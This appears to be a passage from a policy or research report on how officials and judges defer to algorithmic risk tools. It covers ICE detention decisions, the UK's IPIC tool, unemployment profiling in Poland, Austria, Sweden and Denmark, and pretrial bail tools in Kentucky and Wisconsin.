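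Because the change was sudden, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could compare decisions just before and just after it. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. The tool now recommended detention for many more people, but officers rejected such recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

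This comparison helps to separate the software's effect from that of the administration's general policy. Orders issued months earlier would have affected decisions on both sides of the date, so they cannot easily explain a sudden drop in June. The comparison cannot rule out that the drop was caused by an instruction that reached officers at the same time as the new software. It is still much better evidence of the software's effect than the news reports that detention of people with no criminal history tripled, because that figure also reflects changes in whom ICE arrested.

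Another part of the 2017 change may have mattered more than removing the release recommendation. ICE also altered the flight-risk scores, and the tool began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Together these changes led it to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman could not measure how much the new scores and the new recommendations each contributed. In early 2013 the tool had recommended release for fewer than one person in a hundred, and before the 2017 change officers rejected release recommendations well over half the time. If release recommendations were still rare in 2017, the drop in referrals probably mattered more, because a referral had let a supervisor release someone without contradicting the tool.

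### What the New York case showed

Release rates fell much further in New York than nationally. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a secret "No-Release Policy" in mid-2017, accompanied by the new version of the tool. According to the complaint, the release rate from June 2017 to September 2019 was 3 per cent. Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a summary of the court's opinion, reports evidence from Hausman that the rate fell from roughly 30–40 per cent in 2013–14 to 1–2 per cent in 2018–19.

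Hausman was a witness for the plaintiffs. In the *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), he states that he was a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until July 2019 and worked with the tool's data there. But his figures came from ICE's own records, and his later journal article also found that releases fell.

If the software had had the same effect in New York as elsewhere, it would have halved the release rate there. Instead, the rate fell by more than nine-tenths. Part of the difference may date from the 2015 revision, since the comparison starts in 2013, but the local office's own policy probably explains much of the rest.

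The court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. According to the UCLA Law COVID Behind Bars Data Project's *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), ICE had to set aside the No-Release Policy and resume deciding each case individually. The plaintiffs soon went back to court. In NYCLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, they said an ICE official had revealed that the agency had refused to stop using the altered tool.

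A settlement in 2022 did not end the dispute. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025, *Reported: ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*). These figures imply only about 500 people. Most of that period fell under the Biden administration, so the practice had outlasted the administration that introduced it. The Bronx Defenders, who represent the plaintiffs together with the NYCLU, report in *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that a judge later ordered ICE to comply and to accept continued monitoring.

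### Did ICE officers still have discretion?

After the change in June 2017, the statute still allowed ICE to release the same people, and a supervisor could still reject any recommendation, but releasing someone took more work and carried more personal risk. Before the change, an officer handling a low-risk person's case might agree with the tool or pass an open case to her supervisor. Afterwards she more often had to contradict a recommendation to detain, write down why, and expect her supervisor to reverse her. If the person absconded, she could no longer point out that the tool had recommended release. An agency can therefore narrow officers' discretion by removing one of a tool's possible recommendations, without asking the legislature or announcing a new rule.

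The effort of writing a reason cannot by itself explain why officers followed the tool so closely. They also had to give reasons for rejecting recommendations to release, yet they rejected most of them, while almost never rejecting a recommendation to detain. Some of this difference is expected because the tool recommended detention for people whom the law required ICE to hold. But when the tool began recommending detention in June 2017 for many people it would not previously have recommended detaining, overrides rose only slightly.

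Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the pattern. Judges who set bail in criminal cases do not answer to a supervisor, as ICE officers do, and they overrode recommendations to detain far more often. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, place more weight on a punitive culture among ICE officers. They report that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly every migrant without bond, whatever their risk level. The two explanations are compatible, since officers who prefer detention will readily accept a tool that recommends it, and those who don't will find it hard to reject the recommendation if their supervisors prefer detention.

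### IPIC: a reason for "no" but not for "yes"

In Britain, the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC from the Home Office, including an impact assessment, a training guide and manuals for caseworkers and managers, some of them redacted. According to the group, the training materials refer to recommendations on deportation, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The group reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. It argues that this design pushes them towards accepting, in an area where mistakes can do catastrophic harm.

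The Home Office describes IPIC as a way to organise work. In a statement quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, it said the tool applies "business rules". These include or exclude cases according to set conditions and produce a recommendation about which immigration action to consider next. The aim is to let staff spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next suitable case.

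On this description, IPIC is closer to a sorted list of tasks than to a risk score, and a recommendation to consider deporting someone is not yet a decision to deport. The Home Office's point is fair, but it does not address the criticism about reasons, because an official who thinks the suggested action is wrong for a particular person still has to do extra work to reject it. The order of the list also matters to the people on it, because officials will act sooner on the cases it puts first.

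The documents show how the Home Office set up the procedure, but not how officials use it. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how often officials reject recommendations, and preferably what happened when the Home Office introduced or changed the requirement. Hausman had such data for ICE, but no comparable study of IPIC has appeared.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which deals with the electronic monitoring of migrants. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the tools. It is unclear whether the ICO has since ruled on the complaint or the Home Office has changed IPIC.

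### What reasons are for, and what they cost

There is a good case for asking officers to explain an override, because a written reason gives a reviewer something to check and discourages officers from departing from a recommendation out of prejudice or habit. If many officers give the same reason, that can also reveal a fault in the tool. Where ICE's tool returned "supervisor to determine", supervisors had the most freedom to decide but left the least explanation of their decisions.

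Having to give reasons can also improve people's decisions. Hausman cites Mummolo's study of what happened when the New York City police began requiring more paperwork for street stops. Officers then stopped fewer people, and a larger share of their searches found contraband, apparently because they had dropped some of their weakest stops. But that paperwork applied to an intrusive act, whereas IPIC's requirement applies whenever an official disagrees with the software, even if the official wants to do something less intrusive.

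A simple model shows how this affects decisions. Suppose an official thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong decision in either direction is a loss of *L* to her. Rejecting the recommendation requires a written reason, which takes effort *c*. Her expected loss, including effort, is *pL* if she accepts and (1 − *p*)*L* + *c* if she rejects. She will reject only if *p* is greater than ½ + *c*/(2*L*).

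If *c* is a fifth of *L*, she will reject the recommendation only if she is more than 60 per cent sure it is wrong. Her remaining overrides should be better on average, but she will accept some recommendations she believes are probably mistaken. If the outcome matters so little to her that *c* is as large as *L*, she will never reject anything. The same form can therefore have little effect on a conscientious official with time to spare but stop an overworked or indifferent one from rejecting recommendations.

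Requiring equally demanding reasons for accepting and rejecting a recommendation removes this bias, because *c* then applies to both choices and the threshold returns to one half. It also takes more staff time, which is a serious objection for an agency that introduced a tool to save it. If officials reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations and each reason takes three minutes, explaining only the rejections takes two and a half hours, while explaining every decision takes 50 hours.

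The time needed to record reasons looks smaller next to what is at stake in detention. Three minutes for each of 350,000 ICE assessments would add up to 17,500 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time staff. Evans and Koulish put the cost of holding one person at $208 a night. The quality of the reasons is a harder problem, because officers who have to justify every acceptance may soon paste in the same sentence each time. An agency could limit this by requiring reasons only for serious measures such as detention or deportation, whether or not the tool recommended them, and by having someone check a sample against the case files.

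## Profiling the unemployed in Poland, Austria and Sweden: a category that decides what help is offered

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. Like the British immigration tool, it required staff to give a reason only when they rejected its result. Accepting a profile also determined which kinds of help the person could get. In the first six months, counsellors accepted 99.4 per cent of the software's proposed profiles. Employment services in Austria and Sweden have also linked help to computed categories, and Danish researchers have asked caseworkers what support they would want from a computer.

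### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

The Polish software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and gender, came from the job centre's records, and the counsellor entered the other sixteen while interviewing the jobseeker. Each answer or combination of answers scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people the designers considered harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, applied weights and compared the result with fixed boundaries. It then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

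AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the people in each profile, and HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, gave the share of the unemployed in each.

| Profile | Typical members | Help the law provided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified, active people likely to find work soon | Job placement, and other help in "justified cases" | 2% |
| II | People who lack skills or education but seem promising | Placement and careers advice, with training, subsidised work or help to start a business as options | 65% |
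| III | People with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction | A few special programmes, which many areas did not offer | 33% |

People in profile II had the widest choice of help but also the strictest duties. If they refused to cooperate, they could lose their registration, and with it their free health insurance. People in profile III could apply for almost no help, and Poland's state auditors later concluded that this lack of support had helped keep them unemployed.

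The interview sounded like an open conversation, but the counsellor had to match each reply to a fixed list of answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. If a woman said she had a bad back and nobody to look after her children, the counsellor had to decide which was the main obstacle, and she would probably not know which he had chosen. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the list of answers because it feared that jobseekers would manipulate the result. This also meant that jobseekers, who knew the most about their own circumstances, couldn't correct a wrong entry.

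Some of the questions went beyond what the law expected of jobseekers. One asked what they would do to improve their chances, and the possible answers included working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude.

### A target for the size of each group

The statute, as quoted by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), defined a profile as the range of help appropriate to a person's needs. But the ministry's internal papers show that it adjusted the formula's points and boundaries until about 20 per cent of people in the test data fell into profile I, 60 per cent into profile II and 20 per cent into profile III. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and expected this to change the profiles of more than one in ten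 unemployed people.

Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, analysed these papers and the scoring rules, some of which the digital-rights group Panoptykon had obtained by suing the ministry. They found unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model, and concluded that the designers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions. The ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work, so a Polish profile, unlike the risk scores used in child protection, did not predict a defined event.

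This makes it hard to say what would count as a mistaken profile. A hotline screener who doubts a score can ask whether the child is likely to enter foster care, whereas a Polish counsellor could only ask whether the help attached to the profile suited the person, which the formula was not designed to determine.

The ministry had a practical reason for wanting fixed proportions. In 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people had received a place on any employment programme, while about 90 per cent belonged to a group that the law treated as a priority. Staff therefore had wide discretion over who got a place. The official purpose of profiling was to make these choices less subjective, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues learned that, unofficially, it was also a way to cope with too few staff and too little money. Discretion moved away from the counsellors, as Bovens and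 Zouridis would have expected, but much of it went to the ministry rather than to programmers.

The actual shares differed from the target, most of all in profile I. One possible reason is that people who find work quickly soon leave the register, so they make up a smaller share of the people registered at any given time than of new registrants.

### How often counsellors changed a profile

The figure usually cited for Poland, that staff changed about 0.6 per cent of profiles, comes from the ministry's data for the first half-year. Of the staff who did profiling, 51.7 per cent changed none. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think changes probably became more common later, but even then they stayed below 4 per cent.

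As the opening example of 1,000 cases showed, such a rate is not enough to show whether officers are deferring to a tool. A 2019 survey is more informative because it asked one randomly chosen staff member in each of 190 job centres what they did when a computed profile seemed wrong.

| When the profile seemed wrong | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Always changed it | 18% |
| Mostly changed it | 40% |
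| Changed it in half of cases | 9% |
| Mostly left it | 24% |
| Never changed it | 9% |

A third of the staff said they usually or always let a profile stand when they believed it was wrong, which is direct evidence of deference. But the majority said they usually corrected such profiles. If counsellors changed about 60 per cent of the profiles they thought were wrong, and changed less than 4 per cent of all profiles, then they thought fewer than 7 per cent were wrong. This estimate is rough, because it combines figures from different years and staff may exaggerate how often they correct profiles. Still, it suggests that most profiles went unchanged because the counsellor saw nothing to object to or had not looked closely enough to form a view.

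Counsellors in Poland could also influence the result without recording an override or giving an explanation. Researchers found that some chose which answers to enter with the resulting profile in mind, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the jobseeker. The official figure therefore understates how much counsellors intervened. Spanish police officers could in theory do the same with VioGén's form.

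The *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2016), the regulation on profiling, also allowed a job centre to set a new profile if a person's situation changed during an agreed plan of action. Either the job centre or the jobseeker could decide that the change justified a new profile, but the job centre did not have to set one. The rules gave jobseekers no way to contest the original profile. According to HIIG, it was difficult in practice to get a category changed.

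### Time, fear and help that did not exist

According to AlgorithmWatch, staff rarely overrode the software, mostly because they lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Having to justify changes in writing made both problems worse.

A third explanation, that staff believed the computer was objective, has less support. The ministry presented the tool as scientific and warned that subjective judgement would cause errors. But in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff can follow a tool they don't believe in if disagreeing with it is more trouble than it's worth.

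The effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the workplace, because Poland introduced the questionnaire, the duty to justify changes and the new categories together. Comparing job centres helps a little, since they all had the same software but almost a third made no changes in the first half-year. At the average rate, a job centre that profiled 1,000 people would have changed six profiles, so chance is unlikely to explain why so many changed none. AlgorithmWatch also found that the computer's result effectively settled the profile in many places, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. The interface may have kept changes rare everywhere, but local management, workload or the mix of jobseekers must explain why some job centres made none.

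In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Her study of the Polish tool found that policy, organisation, professional practice and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it.

The link between profile and entitlement probably also gave counsellors a reason to leave a profile alone even if they thought it was wrong, because the correct one would not have helped the jobseeker. Moving someone from profile III to profile II gave him the right to apply for more programmes, but most job centres had few places to offer. It also exposed him to stricter duties and the risk of losing his health insurance.

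The simple model of overrides used for the Home Office tool shows how these causes strengthen one another. If the effort of writing a reason equals a fifth of what the counsellor thinks is at stake, she changes a profile when she is more than 60 per cent sure that it is wrong. If only one in five people she moves to profile II will get a place on a programme, the expected benefit falls to a fifth. The effort then equals the benefit even when she is certain, so she never changes a profile. Shortening the form would help in the first case, but in the second the job centre would also need more places.

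### Why Poland gave up profiling

The system ended because of a flaw in its legal basis. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified which personal data job centres could use for profiling. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019 and did not replace the legal basis.

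State auditors had already found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because its scoring rules treated women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in profile III. These findings did not depend on showing that counsellors had stopped using their judgement, and the Tribunal's objection would have applied even if counsellors had checked every profile carefully.

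### Austria and Sweden: a forecast and the adviser's last word

The Austrian employment service (AMS) built a model that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes three groups: people with high chances of finding a job within half a year, people with poor prospects over the next two years, and people in between. The support offered differed between the groups.

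The two outer groups are defined by forecasts over different periods, so the middle group contains everyone who meets neither condition. An adviser who sees "medium" cannot convert it into a single probability, whereas a child-protection worker in Colorado could do so using the chart beside the score. A jobseeker might be in the middle group because he will probably need nine months to find work, or because his prospects are uncertain over any period, and jobseekers in these two situations might need quite different help.

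The AMS maintained that the adviser always made the final decision. Whether this was true in practice became a legal question in August 2020, when Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned its decision in December 2023, shortly after the EU's highest court had ruled on credit scores in the SCHUFA case. The courts now also had to consider how strongly the computed group guided the adviser, because a formal right to decide no longer settled the question.

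The Polish experience shows that, to answer that question, it would help to know how long advisers have for each interview, what they do when they think someone has been put in the wrong group, and whether that person would be offered any help in a more suitable one.

In Sweden, the employment service uses a statistical assessment to steer jobseekers towards or away from a programme in which outside providers prepare them for work. Caseworkers should normally follow the assessment and may depart from it only for certain reasons, whereas in Poland any reason could in principle justify a change if the counsellor wrote it down. The Swedish restriction can prevent favouritism, but it depends heavily on a good list of accepted reasons. A caseworker who learns something important in an interview cannot use it to change the result if the rules do not recognise it.

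### What Danish caseworkers want from a computer

Denmark's employment service also has a model that predicts long-term unemployment, and caseworkers struggled to see what it was for. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) instead asked caseworkers which decisions they would like help with. About 35 of them attended a workshop, though only nine or ten had worked in job centres. They discussed an invented case, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, and then voted on four decisions.

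| Decision | Computer may decide | Computer may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin an internship gently | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether a health assessment calls for a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The votes suggest broad support for advice and little for automation, except in requesting medical records, which many considered routine. Interviews with job-centre staff made even that decision seem more complicated. Some jobseekers take a request for their records as a sign of distrust, so asking too early can damage the relationship that later cooperation depends on. A person leaving a psychiatric hospital may also not have a diagnosis yet. Flügge and colleagues concluded that caseworkers, too, oversimplify their decisions when they consider them in the abstract,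 which is a good reason for designers not to rely on a workshop alone.

Caseworkers often wanted the computer's advice to help them persuade other people. A manager has to approve the job centre's spending on medical records, so a computer's recommendation could strengthen the caseworker's argument for requesting them. It could also help to persuade a jobseeker that an internship had worked for others in the same position. In Poland, by contrast, staff worried about having to defend themselves against the computer's result.

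One participant wanted prompts, such as a notice that a jobseeker had completed none of his last nine internships. But he did not want the system to archive the advice, because he was still the specialist who had to decide. Without a record, he would not have to fear explaining later why he had departed from the advice, but a reviewer could not tell whether he had considered it. Others worried about losing their skills, like people who can no longer find their way without satellite navigation, or about no longer asking colleagues for a second opinion.

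The files such a system would learn from can also be misleading. One caseworker described a woman who had used cannabis for years. Addiction did not exempt her from the duties of a jobseeker, but the caseworker registered her as on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment. A model trained on these records would count her as ill, without taking account of the addiction or the caseworker's reason for bending the rule.

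For her dissertation, *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, Petersen (2021) spent three years doing fieldwork in two Danish municipalities. One of its papers, written with three colleagues, takes its title from the words "We would never write that down" and examines the informal categories that job-centre staff use to fit people into the official ones. These include judgements of a person's character, which caseworkers kept out of the file because they thought it would be wrong to put them in writing.

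A model cannot use such judgements, but they may lead a caseworker to disagree with the category it computes. If she then has to give a reason, she must either record something she believes does not belong in a file or find a more acceptable explanation. Keeping the judgement out of the file may spare the jobseeker a label that later caseworkers would see, but it may also prevent others from challenging her prejudice.

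## Pretrial release in Kentucky and Wisconsin: what a recommendation adds to a score

When an agency introduces or changes several parts of a tool at once, as the Polish ministry and ICE did, it is hard to tell which part affected officers' decisions. Studies of bail hearings in American criminal courts separate these effects better. Unlike most officers, the judges and magistrates who decide these cases do not answer to a supervisor, and many have to win elections to keep their jobs. Findings about them should therefore be applied to call screeners or employment advisers with caution.

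After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant until trial, which often include paying bail. Judges are supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Pretrial scores predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

### Kentucky's default for low and moderate scores

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial score since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. The March 2011 version was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, such as whether the defendant had missed court before. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours after the defendant arrived at the jail, a court employee described the case to a judge over the phone.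 The employee could mention the risk level but did not give the points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

On 8 June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, attached a recommendation to these levels. It advised judges to allow low- and moderate-risk defendants release without payment, which *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls "lenient bail". It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The law also required the phone call to include the risk level. A judge who still wanted to require money had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

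Legislators wanted to reduce a growing jail and prison population, and they set the cutoff for recommending lenient bail far from existing practice. The recommendation covered scores below 14, which meant the low and moderate levels and about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges already did would have covered only scores below 4. Legislators could have used either cutoff with the same scores. In 2014, by contrast, ICE adjusted its tool to fit the decisions its officers were already making.

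Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky law, found in 2018 that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually went back to their old habits. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), she and Jennifer Doleac reported that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. They also found that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Changing bail terms may not change the jail population much, because some defendants who have to pay bail can afford it and go home.

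### The effect of the recommendation alone

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright wanted to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She could try to do this because Kentucky's judges already had the score before June 2011 and the formula did not change until mid-2013. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from this period. She left out minor offences for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since these would have changed the mix of cases.

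Her simpler comparison sets low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, against high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient bail in the first group rose by 15 percentage points relative to the second, from a starting level of 31 per cent, an increase of about half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where they were advised not to.

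The second comparison covers only cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have almost the same predicted risk, but only those with 13 have a recommendation for lenient bail. The two groups also differ in the label the judge hears, "moderate" or "high", and in the share with an earlier felony conviction, which jumps from about 40 to 60 per cent at the line. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in lenient bail before the law from the gap after it.

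| Gap in lenient bail between the two sides of the line | Size | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | Risk label, felony convictions |
| After the law | 12.7 points | Risk label, felony convictions, recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | Recommendation |

Judges gave lenient bail in 16 per cent of cases with a risk score of 14, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40 per cent.

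This figure may be slightly too high. Before the law, some judges may never have asked for the risk level, in which case part of the change came from hearing "moderate" for the first time. To estimate how many judges this affected, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). At the upper line, the label's effect can then be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). Judges newly hearing the label would account for no more than 1.6 of the 6.2 points (8.1 − 6.5), which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 per cent, as the effect of the recommendation itself.

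The true uncertainty is wider than this range, because the calculation treats each estimate as exact and the data from before the law cover less than three months. Albright's estimate for these borderline cases also fell from 50 per cent in the March 2024 draft to 40 per cent in the November 2024 version. In December 2025 Albright listed the paper as under revision for an economics journal.

A further test makes the basic finding more credible. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored 0, meaning they had no missed court dates, pending cases or earlier convictions. A judge can see without any tool that such a person is low risk, so she should have learned nothing new from the label. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66 per cent.

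### Protection from blame

Kentucky's recommendations affected the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level and could have worked out the recommendation from it. The recommendations must therefore have done more than give judges information. Albright's explanation is that they made lenient mistakes less damaging to the judge personally.

When a judge at a bail hearing releases someone who soon commits a crime, people can see that the decision was wrong, but if she sets bail that a defendant cannot pay, nobody will know whether he would have stayed out of trouble. A judge worried about her reputation therefore has a reason to be harsh even when she thinks the defendant is probably harmless.

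In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge's expected loss from lenient bail is *pM*, where *p* is the probability of misconduct and *M* is the blame she would receive for it. Her expected loss from harsh bail is *qD*, where *q* is the probability that the defendant stays in jail and *D* is her loss if he does. She chooses lenient bail if *p* is less than *qD*/*M*. If *q* is one half, *D* is 2 and *M* is 10, she gives lenient bail to anyone whose risk is below 10 per cent. If the recommendation halves *M*, because she can point out that she followed the legislature's advice, the limit rises to 20 per cent, even though her forecast for each defendant has not changed.

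A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it and turns out to be wrong looks reckless. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

Judicial elections provide more systematic evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the tool more without making their decisions noticeably better. This motive is hard to study in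 online experiments such as Green and Chen's, because the participants do not face re-election.

None of this shows directly that Kentucky's judges were thinking about blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe more generally how a recommendation could change what people prefer to do as well as what they believe. Judges may also have respected the legislature's view of how much risk was acceptable, or disliked having to give a reason, though that dislike seems unlikely to explain much because the reason took only a few words. In a shorter summary of the study, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which is consistent with all of these explanations.

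Stevenson's finding that the effect faded also somewhat weakens the blame explanation, since the law continued to offer judges the same protection. Judges may have paid special attention to the law while it was new, or learned that nobody examined their reasons. The protection also depends on whether the public accepts the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' concerns about legitimacy, points out that a score that misrepresents risk can undermine both itself and the officials who use it.

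If Albright is right, it matters a great deal whether a recommendation is to release or to detain. Kentucky's recommendations protected judges when they chose release, which they had found personally risky, whereas a recommendation to detain adds protection to a choice that was already safer for them. This may help to explain why ICE officers rejected most recommendations to release but almost none to detain.

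### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in many American counties. Judges there choose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail, and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The PSA uses nine factors, covering criminal history and age but not race or gender. It gives separate scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance of risk, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond.

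The judge received the PSA for a random selection of hearings. For the other hearings, the researchers calculated what it would have recommended without showing it to her. Because judges saw the scores and the recommendation together, the trial cannot separate their effects as Albright's study does. Its strength is that chance alone decided which of the judges' decisions the tool could influence.

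In the first analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the PSA made little difference overall to judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
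|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

In Wisconsin, judges who saw the PSA set cash bail more often when it recommended cash bail and less often when it did not. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. In Kentucky, the recommendation could only encourage lenience, which may be one reason it changed the overall rate there.

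### Counting errors that nobody can see

The agreement rate rose from 70 to 76 per cent, but this does not show whether judges made better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then causes no trouble, or imposes cash bail on someone who would have caused trouble with a signature bond. When the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done with a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

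Random assignment avoids part of the problem. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 cases. Without the tool, judges give 750 defendants signature bonds, and 600 of them behave well while 150 do not. With the tool, judges give 740 defendants signature bonds, and 610 behave well while 130 do not. Let *N* be the unknown number of defendants in each group who would behave well if given a signature bond. Because the cases were assigned at random, *N* should be about the same in both groups.

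Judges without the tool make 150 visible errors and *N* − 600 invisible ones, in which they impose cash bail on harmless people. Judges with the tool make 130 visible errors and *N* − 610 invisible ones. The totals are *N* − 450 and *N* − 480, so the tool prevents 30 errors whatever *N* is. The researchers can therefore tell whether the tool changes the number of errors without knowing the total. The method assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

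In the actual trial, judges followed the recommendation a little more often when they were shown the PSA, but their error rate did not change significantly.

The trial never let the PSA decide by itself, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how well it would have done. Where the tool and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements affect the comparison. In the group without the PSA, the tool would have imposed cash bail in 195 cases where the judge did not, and the outcomes of those cases are on record. In 89 others, the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would not have, so the outcome without cash bail is unknown. Even if all 89 people would have behaved well, which is the assumption most favourable to the tool, the judges would still have made fewer errors than the tool if at least 143 of the 195 people they treated more leniently behaved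 well.

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben-Michael and colleagues used formal bounds based on the same idea. They found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than judges, with or without its help, in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It mostly erred by recommending cash bail for people who would have been harmless. They also tested a large language model as a substitute for the judge, and it also did worse.

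These error rates give equal weight to unnecessary cash bail and a release that goes wrong. The method allows other weights, and the PSA would look better with much more weight on new crimes than on unnecessary bail. The results also come from interim data in a single county.

### How good are judges' overrides?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions in another court, in a large mid-Atlantic city, and reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. The judges paid attention to the tool, since release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain. But they often overrode it, for both low- and high-risk defendants.

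To judge those overrides, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They did this by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants with similar scores, and 10 of them fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. A more lenient judge with comparable cases releases 90, and 16 fail. The 20 extra releases led to six more failures, so if the trend continued, releasing all 100 would lead to about 19. With estimates like these, researchers can compare a judge's results with those of a rule that releases the same share of defendants but chooses them strictly by score.

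Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

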